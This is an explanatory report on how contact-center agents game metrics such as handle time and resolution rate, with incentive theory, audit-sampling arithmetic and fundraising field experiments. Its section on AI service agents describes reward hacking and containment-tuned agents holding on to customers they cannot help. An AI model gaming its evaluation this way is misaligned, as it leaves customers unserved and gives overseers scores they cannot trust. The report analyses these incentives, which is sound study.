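# Contact Center Metric Gaming and What It Shows About Deploying AI Service Agents

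## How contact centers measure their agents and what counts as gaming

A contact center is the part of a company, or of its contractor, that answers customers by phone, chat or email. Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, had about 38,000 service workers by 2024 and took up to a million chats a day during big sales, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Managers cannot follow that many conversations, so centers judge their human agents largely by numbers, such as how long a contact lasts, how often the agent passes it on, and how many problems are marked as solved. Gaming means improving a score in a way that does not help, or that harms, the service the score is meant to measure.

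Take a customer whose phone company has charged her twice for the same month. A human agent who traces both payments, cancels one and writes up the case needs 12 minutes. Now suppose she gets three calls of five minutes each. The first agent tells her the charge will drop off by itself. It doesn't, and when she calls back two days later a second agent promises to alert the billing department and never does. Two days after that she reaches a third agent, has both payment references ready, and gets her refund. If a center treated every customer one way or the other, its figures would look like this:

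| Measure | One 12-minute call | Three 5-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Average handle time | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Calls per agent-hour | 5 | 12 |
| Resolution rate, on the agent's own word | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Resolution rate, if a repeat call within seven days counts as failure | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Paid time per problem | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Problems actually solved per agent-hour | 5 | 4 |

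The worse service looks more than twice as good on the two speed measures, although the center paid for three extra minutes and the customer had to queue and explain herself three times. The number of solved calls depends on how the center defines "solved". If agents mark their own calls, the center records 12 solved calls an hour. With a seven-day rule it records four, which is the correct number. With a 24-hour window, all three calls count as solved again, because the customer waited two days between calls.

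Researchers' measures also depend on how a resolved issue is defined. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) measured 5,172 support agents by issues resolved per hour, which it split into time per chat, chats handled per hour and the share successfully resolved. The first two can be measured with a clock, but the share resolved depends on somebody's rule, and any error in that rule carries into the overall figure.

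### The common metrics

Most of the definitions are old. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes the reports that a center's phone switch typically produces every half hour. Handle time is the time an agent spends on one contact, which consists of talk time, hold time, and the work that remains after the customer hangs up. Schedule adherence compares the time agents were logged in and ready for calls with their scheduled time, and managers use it to catch unplanned breaks. Service level is the share of calls answered within a time limit, usually 20 or 30 seconds. It describes the center more than any one agent, since an agent affects it mainly by being free for the next call. Transfer rate is the share of contacts that an agent passes to another agent.

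Contact centers have never agreed on one rule for measuring resolution rate, the share of contacts recorded as solved. In 2003 centers typically had someone listen to a random sample of calls and judge whether each needed more work, and Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum knew of no widespread formal scheme for managing the results. A trade guide, Call Centre Helper's *First Contact Resolution*, rejects two simpler methods. Asking agents to confirm their own resolutions invites abuse, and the customer may discover only later that the fix failed. Counting repeat calls is inaccurate if the time window is too short or the customer is calling about something else. The guide suggests instead sending the customer a summary a few days later and letting them reopen the case.

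Repeat contact, the same customer returning about the same problem within a set period, is a useful but rough measure. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Not all of these reflect bad service, because agents can't settle some problems the same day, such as a parcel still in transit. Satisfaction surveys are weak for a different reason, since only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating. Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, considers survey-based resolution figures suspect because few customers reply and those who do are self-selected, but it believes most centers rely on such figures.

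Centers usually combine several of these metrics into a scorecard, a weighted set by which they judge or pay an agent. Taobao, for example, paid its workers for the number of chats they resolved, multiplied by a quality coefficient. Centers add metrics because a job has several parts, and paying for only one draws effort away from the others. But Bartel (2017) notes in *Multitasking at work* that with more metrics, employees may no longer understand the incentive plan.

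Contact centers keep handle time on the scorecard because labor is their main expense. Salaries make up 60% to 70% of a typical center's operating costs, according to Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum. *Service times in call centers* (Gans, Liu and colleagues, 2010) reports managers of centers with thousands of agents saying that one second more or less on the average call can be worth millions of dollars a year. That looks high for all but the largest operations. The US bank in the same study took 200,000 to 270,000 calls on a weekday, and about a fifth of them reached a human agent. One extra second on each of those calls would add 11 to 15 hours of work a day, or around $100,000 a year at an assumed $30 an hour and 250 working days. An extra minute would cost the bank $5 million to $7 million a year on the same assumptions, and the calls in the billing example differ by seven minutes. Shorter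 calls also free agents sooner, which shortens the queue and raises the service level.

### Three behaviors and the innocent acts they resemble

An agent under pressure to keep calls short can hang up on customers, transfer them needlessly, or close their cases before solving the problem (premature closure), and each of these leaves a different trace.

| Metric | Hang-up | Needless transfer | Premature closure |
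|---|---|---|---|
| Handle time | Falls | Falls for the agent who transfers | Falls |
| Transfer rate | Unchanged, or falls if the agent would have transferred the call | Rises | Unchanged, or falls likewise |
| Resolution rate, on the agent's word | Rises if the agent marks the call solved | Depends on who gets the credit | Rises |
| Repeat contact | Rises if the customer tries again | Often unchanged, since she is still on the line | Rises if she returns within the window |
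| Satisfaction survey | Low, if she gets a survey | Low, but the score may land on the next agent | Low, if she answers |
| Schedule adherence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Share answered within the limit | Rises, until customers call back | Rises on the first line, falls on the expert's | Rises, until customers come back |

Tracking repeat contact detects hang-ups and premature closure fairly well but needless transfers poorly. Schedule adherence detects none of the three, because an agent can be at the desk and ready for calls all day and still cut every call short.

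Amas Tenumah, who started as a call center worker and went on to run centers, told the journalist Chris Colin that many disconnections are deliberate, because agents fear a penalty when their average handle time rises and a quick hang-up lowers it. Colin repeated this on 99% Invisible's *Your Call Is Important to Us*, but it is one insider's account and includes no count. Gans, Liu and colleagues found that calls ended by the agent were shorter on average than other calls, which fits Tenumah's account, and they cite earlier research that had exposed agents at a bank hanging up on customers. But an agent may also end a call because the caller is abusive or the line has gone silent. Lines also drop on their own, and Tenumah blamed some disconnections on companies that buy cheaper long-distance connections. A bad line should affect every agent on it about equally, so a cluster of very short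 calls among a few agents is more suspicious than the same number spread over the whole floor.

Transfers are harder to judge because many are justified. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model an agent with an ordered list of possible fixes, each with its own duration and chance of success. When a fix fails, the agent can try the next one, make a "warm" transfer by staying on to brief the expert, or make a "cold" one by sending the customer to the next channel without explanation. The best choice depends on how many attempts have failed and how busy the agent's and expert's lines are. The same transfer can therefore be correct at one time of day and wasteful at another, and a monthly transfer rate combines both kinds. The model assumes an agent on flat pay who acts in the firm's interest, so it describes when a transfer is justified. A needless transfer departs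 from that policy and saves the agent trouble. Customers in the researchers' survey preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait, but an agent trying to save time has reason to prefer cold ones. Penalizing transfers can also hurt customers. In the experiments behind *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, transfer rates fell disproportionately low under monetary penalties, which in a real center would leave some customers with an agent who cannot help them.

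In the log, a chat that an agent closed too early looks much like one in which the customer stopped replying. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examined chats in which the customer wrote while waiting in the queue but never wrote again after an agent joined. Such chats made up between 3% and 70% of conversations at 17 companies, 22% on average. At one US telecommunications company, the researchers trained a model to classify these chats from their text. It classed about half as customers who had left before anyone served them, and the rest as customers who had received an answer but not acknowledged it. An agent who closes such a chat has done nothing wrong, but an agent who closes a chat thirty seconds after asking the customer a question may have.

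The definition of gaming above is based on conduct, but evaluators often want to know the motive too, and they blur the two. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a checklist for an automated grader, a model that scores conversations in place of a human evaluator. The alternative wordings for one item, "work avoidance", include whether the agent chose not to assist the customer and whether the agent failed to help. The second agent in the billing example certainly failed to help, but a transcript of the call may not show whether this was a choice.

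### When the center does the gaming

A contact center can also benefit from gaming metrics, because it reports figures to its executives, its clients or a regulator. Unlike its agents, it can decide what to count.

Service level is the simplest case. According to Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, the standard report counts only calls that reach the system that distributes them to agents, so it leaves out callers who get a busy signal. Suppose 1,000 people call, 200 get a busy signal, and agents answer 640 of the remaining 800 within 20 seconds. The center reports a service level of 80%, although only 64% of callers got an answer in time. A manager could improve the reported figure by reducing the number of phone lines at a busy hour, without serving anyone better.

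Resolution is easier to overstate. The research firm Gartner (2024) found that most service organizations usually look at a single staffed channel and ignore what the customer tried before, so someone who struggled with the website for an hour and then phoned counts as solved at first contact. As far as Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues know, every company counts customers who leave its chat queue without notice as served. Companies also set the timers that end inactive chats. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, studied 70,662 chats from 2021 at a US food delivery company, where the system closed 27.3%. They estimate that about 19% of chats closed too early because of a company setting, not agent misconduct. The estimate is rough because they could confirm only 96 cases by hand and inferred the rest statistically.

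Some of these choices are just convenient, or date from a time when storing data was expensive. They become gaming when a center makes or keeps them because they improve the metric. The two levels also reinforce each other. Colin doubts that executives ever order bad service. He says they ask for a number, and the request passes down the organization until an agent finds a way to deliver it.

### AI service agents and their measures

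An AI service agent is a language-model system that talks with customers and may act on their accounts. The one Alibaba tested in August 2024 interpreted the customer's message, chose the next step and carried it out. A human supervisor took over when a monitoring algorithm flagged a problem, or earlier if the supervisor chose to.

Handle time matters much less for an automated system. In the model of Dada and colleagues, a chatbot has a fixed development cost and can serve a virtually unlimited number of customers. Handing a conversation to a person is the expensive step, so companies watch containment, the share of contacts that end in the automated system. The digital bank Nubank uses a stricter measure, the self-service rate. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of support needs resolved without escalation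 to a human. A customer who gives up and closes the app raises containment but should not raise the self-service rate, because her problem was not resolved. Excluding her requires some way of knowing that she gave up. Resolution rate has the same difficulty here as with human agents, and each vendor of these systems has its own definition of a resolution.

A human agent with a handle-time target gains by transferring a hard case, whereas an AI service agent tuned for containment scores better by keeping a customer it cannot help. Adding a satisfaction score creates an incentive to transfer more. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a team can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated users straight to people and leaving the AI the easy ones, though this lowers the self-service rate somewhat. Nubank scores satisfaction separately for its AI and its human experts, so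 such sorting would raise the AI's score and probably lower the humans' score.

An AI service agent has no wage or fear of reprimand to motivate it, so the line between individual and organizational gaming also shifts. The people who write its instructions and choose its targets may game the metrics on its behalf. Training can also produce gaming that nobody wanted, when a system learns to score well on its measure without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

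### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economic theory can predict which scorecards should invite gaming, given assumptions about what agents want, but it cannot establish how common gaming is. The strongest causal evidence comes from field experiments, in which an employer changes pay or monitoring for some workers and compares them with others. Much of the best work of this kind took place in telephone fundraising, where the worker places the call and the person who answers has no problem to solve, so applying its results to customer service requires caution.

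Researchers can use call records to count short calls and repeat contacts across thousands of real conversations, but the records may not show whether the second agent in the billing example was careless or gaming. Agents can explain their own motives, but only some are willing to talk, and their accounts are a poor guide to how often gaming happens. Public auditors can compare a center's published figures with its underlying records, or place test calls with questions they already know the answers to. These checks are better at finding wrong answers and figures that make the center look better than it is than at explaining them.

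Studies of AI service agents in operation involve real customers and real money, but the company running the system often supplies the data or writes the paper, as at Alibaba and Nubank. In a laboratory test, the researcher knows whether the agent completed the task and can change the scoring to see how the agent's behavior changes. But the customer is usually simulated, with no money at stake and no reason to call back if the problem isn't solved.

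## What incentive theory predicts about targets and checks

Economists call whoever sets the pay the principal and whoever does the work the agent. Their early models gave the agent a single task, and the employer's main reason to keep a bonus small was that results depend partly on luck, and people dislike pay that depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good figures on output. Their examples include teachers and factory workers, but the model also fits customer calls. The phone system times each call to the second, while managers learn late, or never, whether the agent solved the problem.

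### Speed against solving

Suppose an agent can focus on finishing a call quickly or on solving the customer's problem, and both are equally tiring. The center pays a bonus for speed but nothing for solving problems, because it can't measure that. An agent who cares only about pay and fatigue will then put all the effort she makes for pay into speed, however small the bonus. She will divide her attention only if extra effort on either task earns her the same amount, so if the center pays nothing for solving problems, it must also pay nothing for speed.

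This is an argument for a flat wage, provided that people on a flat wage do some work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they do, because work isn't unpleasant up to a certain amount. Within that amount, the agent doesn't mind how she splits her time and will follow the employer's wishes. A flat wage therefore produces a moderate amount of effort that goes where the employer wants it. Adding a speed bonus increases effort but directs it to the wrong place. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure. If the job is worth nothing without those qualities, the best contract of the form "fixed sum plus bonus" sets the bonus at zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. It seems harsh to call a home repair worthless without them, but the condition fits calls rather well, since a quick call that solves nothing is worth almost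 nothing to the customer.

Often an agent who speeds up gives up some attention to solving, but not all of it. For that case the model gives the best speed bonus as

bonus = (value of speed − k × value of solving) ÷ (1 + risk term)

where k is the attention to solving that the agent gives up for each extra unit she gives to speed. The risk term grows with the noise in the speed measure and with her dislike of uncertain pay. Say an extra unit of speed is worth $10 to the center and an extra unit of solving $16. If k is one half, the bonus should be no more than $2. If k is one, the top line is negative and the center should pay no speed bonus at all. It doesn't help that handle time is an almost perfect measure of time. A precise clock shrinks the risk term, but the trouble is in the top line.

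k can also be negative. An agent who learns the billing system well gets faster and solves more, and a speed bonus that pushed agents to learn it would help on both counts. So the harm from a speed target depends on how agents speed up, which the theory leaves open.

The other remedy is to measure whether agents solve customers' problems, too. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those who do often check quality carefully. Their general result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every task that competes with it. A center that counts repeat calls within seven days can therefore offer a stronger speed bonus than one that relies on agents' own reports of what they solved. Zhan and Ward (2014) studied this trade-off in call centers, using callbacks as the sign of an unsolved problem. In their later *Staffing,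 Routing, and Payment to Trade off Speed and Quality*, employees choose their own pace and the employer pays them for both speed and quality. In a large system, a simple piece rate is then enough to get employees to work at the pace a manager would have chosen. That result assumes the employer can observe quality, which most centers find difficult.

Adding more measures doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*, an employer who combines enough informative measures can remove the distortion, but should do so only if that combination also measures the agent's performance most precisely. Otherwise the center may do better to accept some distortion.

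A center can also split the work by how easy it is to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best split gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives. One team would handle address changes and balance questions under a speed bonus, and another would handle billing disputes on a flat wage. But someone has to sort the calls correctly first, and agents on the speed bonus still gain by passing slow calls to the other team.

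George Baker's 1992 model adds something the agent knows and the employer doesn't. She sees what kind of call she is on before she decides how to handle it, while the employer sees only the total. On a password reset, she might save a minute by skipping the small talk, without hurting the customer. On the double charge in the earlier example, she can save seven minutes by promising that it will drop off by itself. A bonus for low handle time rewards every minute saved equally, so it gives her the strongest reason to cut short the calls where doing so causes the most damage. Paying for handle time is safe only if the things an agent can do to lower it also improve service. Faster agents may well be better on average, but a correlation between short calls and good service across the floor wouldn't show that cutting a call short helps the customer.

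Private knowledge also lets agents exploit a published scorecard. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) extend the two-task model to an agent who finds one task easier, when the employer doesn't know which. They show that an employer who publishes linear pay formulas, even a menu of them, can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks. In their alternative, the employer draws up two formulas, each favoring one task, and chooses one at random, but doesn't tell the agent which until the work is done. A cautious agent protects herself by doing some of each task, but she also bears more risk, and the employer has to pay her for that. The scheme works best when agents have only a weak preference between the tasks and the employer badly needs both.

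Hiding the weights in a pay formula fails if agents don't mind risk. Someone who cares only about average pay would treat a random choice between two linear formulas as a single formula with the average weights. The same should hold for an AI service agent whose developers train it to maximize its average score, so hiding the weights would do little to balance its conduct.

### When cheating pays

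An agent who rushes her calls is still working, only on the wrong thing. Marking an unsolved case as solved takes no work at all, and there the question is whether she expects to get away with it. Let g be her gain from one false entry, m the chance that the center catches it, and P what she loses in that event, including the gain itself. Let r be her own reluctance, put in money. On average a false entry leaves her with g − mP − r, so cheating pays when

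g > mP + r

Suppose a contact center agent earns a 50-cent bonus for each case she falsely marks "solved", loses $5 if she is caught, and is reluctant enough to lie that doing so feels like losing 10 cents. If she has a 5% chance of being caught, her expected cost is 35 cents, made up of 25 cents in penalties and 10 cents for her reluctance, so she gains by cheating. If the chance is above 8%, she loses by cheating.

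The chance m is the chance that someone checks the case multiplied by the chance that the checker recognizes the false entry. If a reviewer with the recording would recognize only half of false entries, the center has to check 16% of cases to reach the same 8%. The agent acts on her own estimate of m, so checks she never hears about don't deter her.

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) develops a fuller version of this condition for telephone fundraisers, whose employer called donors back to catch invented pledges. In their model, a worker who is caught loses the bonus immediately and risks being dismissed later. Dismissal is a smaller threat to workers who could find a job nearly as good, so checks deter them least. An employer that can't rely on workers' consciences should check some of the work and pay a smaller bonus than it otherwise would,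 because the bonus makes cheating worthwhile.

In theory, a harsh penalty could replace frequent checks. But the fundraising company generally kept its penalties mild because donors sometimes changed their minds, so a denied pledge didn't reliably show that a caller had cheated. A contact center that punished agents for repeat contacts would have the same problem, since customers come back for reasons the agent can't control.

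Economists usually assume that employees weigh these terms rationally, which Nagin and colleagues call the rational cheater model. They contrast it with two accounts from sociology and psychology. In the conscience account, people do what they think a decent employee does, and r is so large that they don't look for chances to cheat. In the impulse account, people give far too much weight to whatever comes first, so this week's bonus outweighs the loss of a job next year. All three fit the same condition with different values for its terms, but they make different predictions about what employees will do when an employer cuts back on checks.

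| Account | When the center cuts checks | Who changes most |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cheating | Gaming rises | Agents who value the job least |
| Conscience | Little changes, or gaming falls if agents had taken the checks as a sign of distrust | No predictable group |
| Impulse | Gaming rises if the checks had brought immediate penalties; a lower risk of dismissal later makes little difference | Agents with poor self-control, whatever the job is worth to them |

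If gaming rises after a center cuts checks, conscience wasn't restraining every agent. To tell rational cheaters from impulsive ones, a researcher also needs to know how much each agent values the job. One workforce can contain both kinds of cheater as well as people restrained by conscience. A modest average rise may come from a few agents who respond strongly while the rest carry on as before. Tighter checks on everyone could then lose the center some goodwill among the agents who weren't cheating.

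### How many calls to check

A manager deciding how many recordings to review often wants to know whether a particular agent is gaming at all. If the agent games a share p of calls and a reviewer picks n of that agent's calls at random, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gamed call is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of calls gamed | Chance with 5 calls | Chance with 20 calls | Chance with 59 calls | Calls needed for 95% |
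|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 14% | 53% | 95% | Over 99% | 20 |

If an agent games one call in twenty and the center reviews five of her calls a month, it will find no gamed calls in about three months out of four. Over a year, it will review 60 calls and have a 95% chance of finding at least one gamed call, if she keeps gaming at that rate and the reviewer recognizes every gamed call. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the share of calls that would be flagged falls to 2.5%, and the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance doubles to 119. This assumes the reviewer's misses are random. An automated grader can score every call, but if it misses one kind of gaming, it may miss it every time, and then no number of reviews will help.

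Plant inspectors use the same arithmetic on shipments. In the tables of the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), a sample of 20 from a lot of 1,000 detects a 14% infestation rate with 95% confidence, which matches the bottom row above. Small lots require slightly smaller samples, because each item drawn leaves fewer behind. If 15 of an agent's 300 calls in a month are gamed, a reviewer needs to check about 54 calls to have a 95% chance of catching at least one gamed call.

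Deterring gaming takes more reviews than the table might suggest. If a center reviews five of an agent's 300 monthly calls, each gamed call has a 1.7% chance of review. Deterring the agent in the cheating example would take an 8% chance, or 24 reviews a month. A center can therefore catch most habitual gamers over a year and still leave each gamed call worth the risk, unless it imposes a severe penalty the first time it catches an agent.

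Finding one gamed call also doesn't establish the rate of gaming. One in 59 is 1.7%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9%. If the reviewer finds none in 59, the rate is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 calls, more than the agent in this example handles in a month. Estimating the rate for the whole floor is feasible, because five calls from each of 200 agents make a sample of 1,000, enough to place a 5% rate between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%.

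If the reviewer picks calls at random, each with the same chance of selection, the gamed share in the sample estimates the gamed share of all calls. But a small random sample can miss a small group of calls. If a tenth of all calls are billing disputes, five random calls will include none of them 59% of the time. A stratified sample guarantees that each group appears, because the reviewer first divides the calls by agent, type of problem or time of day, and then draws at random within each group. The center can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by the group's size.

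A targeted sample consists of calls that look suspicious, such as those an agent ended within a minute. Suppose 5% of all calls are gamed, while the suspicious calls make up 4% of the total and 40% of them are gamed. Five targeted reviews then have a 92% chance of finding at least one gamed call, against 23% for five random reviews. But the targeted sample doesn't show the overall rate, and about two thirds of the gamed calls are outside the suspicious group. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the International Plant Protection Convention's international standard for sampling in plant inspection, lists targeted sampling alongside convenience sampling as a method with no statistical basis. Agents may also learn what triggers a review and keep calls going just past a minute to avoid one. A center that wants to catch gaming and also measure how common it is needs a random sample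 as well as a targeted one.

### Handing the decision to an algorithm

Bonuses and checks both leave the decision with the person who has a reason to distort it. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines when an algorithm should instead decide which customers go on to an expert. The decision depends partly on hard information, such as the customer's account history, which both a person and an algorithm can see. It also depends on soft information that only the person on the line can draw out, such as whether the customer has already tried the standard fix or is too confused to follow it. Nobody can verify soft information afterwards, so the company can't fully write it into a contract, and an agent who transfers a call to save trouble can always say she had a hunch. Letting an algorithm route the calls removes the distorted incentives but also loses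 the soft information.

The paper derives an approximate condition for when the trade is worth making. The algorithm does better when

|a| > c(v) × √v

where a is the distortion that comes from the agent's incentives and v is the variance of the soft information. The factor c(v) adjusts for how many cases sit close to the line between keeping and transferring under each arrangement. When there is very little soft information, it drops out and the condition becomes |a| > √v. As a rough illustration that ignores c(v), suppose a handle-time bonus leads agents to transfer calls as if each were three minutes longer than it is. If what they learn by talking typically changes the estimate by one minute, the algorithm routes better. If it changes the estimate by five, the center should keep the person.

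More soft information makes the algorithm err more, but it can also reduce the harm from the agents' bad incentives. Presumably the cases spread out, so fewer lie close enough to the cutoff for a bias to change the decision. The paper suggests this as one reason people still route cases that are hard to predict.

A hybrid, in which the algorithm screens cases before a person sees them, helps when agents transfer too few cases but not when they transfer too many. The algorithm can send clearly hard cases to the expert before an agent can hold on to them, but the agent can still pass along the easy ones that remain. Screening would suit a center that penalizes transfers and gets too few, as happened in the experiments reported in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*. A center that pushes agents to shorten handle time would still get needless transfers.

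All of this assumes that the algorithm routes customers to minimize the company's costs, with no distorted objective of its own. Dada and colleagues assume much the same of the people in their model. The assumption is fair for a routing rule whose designers counted the full cost of each decision, including the cost of customers coming back, but poor for a system that its developers tune for containment.

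Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They prove that, under their assumptions, an optimized system puts too little effort into any quality that its evaluation leaves out, and they explain reward hacking this way. The proof gives the direction of the error but not its size, which depends partly on how closely the system follows its score and how far it has absorbed what its designers want, much as a person's behavior depends on conscience. They propose estimating this by comparing the system's behavior with and without evaluation.

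An AI service agent also differs from the algorithm in the INSEAD paper because it can ask the customer what she has already tried. It can recover some of the soft information that way, but the center may again be unable to verify why the agent kept a case or handed it off. The center would then be choosing between two decision-makers with distorted incentives and would have to measure the distortion in both.

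## Field experiments on pay and monitoring

If the theory is right, gaming should rise when an employer pays for a number and fall when workers can see that someone checks their work. Three teams of economists tested this in field experiments that changed the pay or the checks for telephone fundraisers, who asked people for pledges, which are promises to donate later. Fundraising is not customer service, but in both jobs the worker records the result of the call, the employer judges or pays her on that record, and the employer learns only later, if ever, whether the record was accurate.

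### Changing the checks that callers could see

Nagin and colleagues studied a company with 16 call sites that paid its callers a salary plus a bonus for beating a pledge target. It paid the bonus before the money arrived, partly because collecting a donation could take months, so a caller could earn more by inventing pledges. To catch this, head office ran callback audits, phoning a share of the supposed donors within hours to confirm their pledges. Each callback cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as necessary.

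At the end of each week, callers and their supervisors learned which pledges had failed the check, and the company deducted those pledges from the caller's bonus. The company never announced what share of pledges it checked, so callers had to infer it from the failures reported to them. Those failures gave them an observed audit rate, the share of their work that they could tell someone had checked.

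In June 1994 the company raised the true callback rate at four sites to 25% but reported only a random part of the results, so the observed rate was lower. It did not tell callers or supervisors. At a site with an observed rate of 5%, head office found about five times as many bad pledges as the callers heard about. The company cut the rate at the other 12 sites from 10% to 5%, which freed money for the extra callbacks.

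| Site | Observed rate before | Observed rate, first half | Observed rate, second half | True rate during the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Other 12 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An employer who checks less usually finds less cheating, even if there is more to find, and this undermines most research on cheating. The hidden callbacks avoided the problem because the company kept checking just as thoroughly at all four sites.

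A pledge can fail a callback for innocent reasons. The company called a failure suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. If the donor remembered pledging but had since changed her mind, the company attributed the failure to bad luck. Donors should change their minds about as often whatever the callers know about audits, so if only suspicious failures rose, that would point to invented pledges.

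On average, the sites had about two suspicious bad calls for every 100 pledges that donors confirmed. They had about three more per 100 when the observed rate was zero than when it was 25%. At site D, the 39 callers who had filled in a survey made 81 suspicious bad calls in one early week and 124 the next, while their innocent bad calls fell from 40 to 27.

The evidence from site D is not quite as convincing as it looks, though. Suspicious calls also rose at site C, from 17 to 28, where callers could see no change in the audits. In the earlier of those two weeks, site D already had more than twice as many suspicious calls per person as any other site, so it may have had more callers inclined to cheat. The second half of the experiment helps address these problems, because the company moved site D back to 10% and put site A on zero.

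Nagin and colleagues also followed individual callers. For each suspicious call that the company did not report in the first week, a caller made about 1.3 the next week. The suspicious calls that the company did report predicted almost no further ones, which suggests that the pattern was not just the same people cheating every week. Over the whole experiment the figure fell to about 0.5, probably because the callers who responded did so at once and then had little room to increase their cheating. When the researchers compared each caller with herself and used only the differences that came from the company's choice of observed rates, they got about 0.7.

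A rough calculation by Nagin and colleagues suggests how callers noticed so fast that the checks had stopped. At a 10% audit rate, a caller who invents four pledges a week and has some honest ones wrongly classed as suspicious would have a one-in-four chance of a week with no reported failures, so one clean week is weak evidence of a change. But the chance that three such callers all have a clean week is under 2%. If they compare results and find that all three did, they can guess that the checks have stopped.

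### Who responded

Most callers did not increase their suspicious calls. At site D, 16 of the 39 surveyed callers made more in the second of those weeks than in the first, and some of those increases were probably due to chance, since 9 of 27 callers at site C also made more. Throughout the experiment, the median caller made almost no suspicious calls, while a caller at the 95th percentile made roughly three to ten a week. Cheating did pay a little, as callers with one suspicious call in the week of the survey earned about $41 a month more than otherwise similar callers with none, or around 5% of their income.

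The survey asked callers whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among those with a poorer opinion of the company, each unreported suspicious call was followed by 1.6 more the next week, compared with 0.9 among the rest. This fits the conscience account, in which people are reluctant to cheat an employer who treats them decently, though callers' opinions of the company could also reflect something else about the callers.

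The rational cheater model predicts that cheating will rise most among people who could easily find an equally good job. Nagin and colleagues found the opposite, with an increase of 1.3 calls among those who expected a hard search and 0.7 among those who expected an easy one. They suggest that some callers expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor impulse control, but they call this highly speculative. The experiment gives stronger support to the prediction that cheating rises when visible checks disappear than to the economists' explanation of why it does.

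The experiment also has a weakness that more calls would not fix. The company randomly assigned observed audit rates among only four sites, which it had picked because donations and bad calls there tended to move together. Callers had chosen where to work, so differences between the four workforces could be mistaken for effects of the audit rate.

### How low an audit rate can go

The site-level estimates give the increase in suspicious bad calls per 100 confirmed pledges, compared with an observed rate of 25%:

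| Observed audit rate | All 16 sites | The four experimental sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 10% | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 5% | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| 2% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0% | +3.1 | +3.1 |

The data rule out zero as a sensible audit rate, but they can't reliably rank the rates between 2% and 10%. At the four experimental sites, almost all the increase in suspicious calls came between audit rates of 2% and zero, which suggests that checking one pledge in fifty works nearly as well as checking one in four. But the figure of 1.9 for all 16 sites at 5% represents a near doubling of the average rate of suspicious calls. That figure comes mainly from the 12 other sites, which all switched in the same week. The analysis made no separate adjustment for the calendar week, so the figure would also reflect anything else that changed at the company that June. It still deserves weight because it draws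 on all 16 sites rather than four.

The same percentage can also mean different numbers of checks per person. A full-time caller collected around 160 pledges a week, so an observed rate of 2% meant about three callbacks a week, or 14 a month. The contact center in the earlier example, which reviews five of an agent's 300 monthly calls, has nearly the same rate but about a third as many checks. Its checks are probably weaker too, because a reviewer with a recording may not recognize a false "solved", while a donor can say at once whether she made a pledge.

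The lost bonus can't explain why behavior changed so much when the audit rate was zero. If the deduction had been the only penalty, an invented pledge would have cost the caller an average of 2% of its value at a 2% audit rate and nothing at zero. That difference is too small to make callers start inventing pledges. Callers may have cared more about their supervisor seeing the weekly report, or feared dismissal, which the company reserved for people with unusually many suspicious calls. Nagin and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people exaggerate small risks but judge a zero risk correctly.

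Suspicious calls rose at site D while the true audit rate was 25%. The auditing did not deter callers because they never heard about it. A contact center that reviews calls but files the results without telling agents can likewise measure gaming but does not deter it. The company's design suggests using both kinds of check. A random sample that agents never hear about would measure gaming, and a smaller sample with results reported to agents every week would limit it.

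The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of punishment, because every reported failure also cost the caller money. The company also didn't report the pledges that passed, so a caller with a clean report couldn't tell whether she had done well or nobody had checked. Telling agents about every review, good or bad, would make a center's checks more visible at little extra cost, but none of the three experiments tried this. An automated grader could supply these reports for every conversation. However, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) caution in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* that employees may react badly to feedback once they learn that it comes from an AI.

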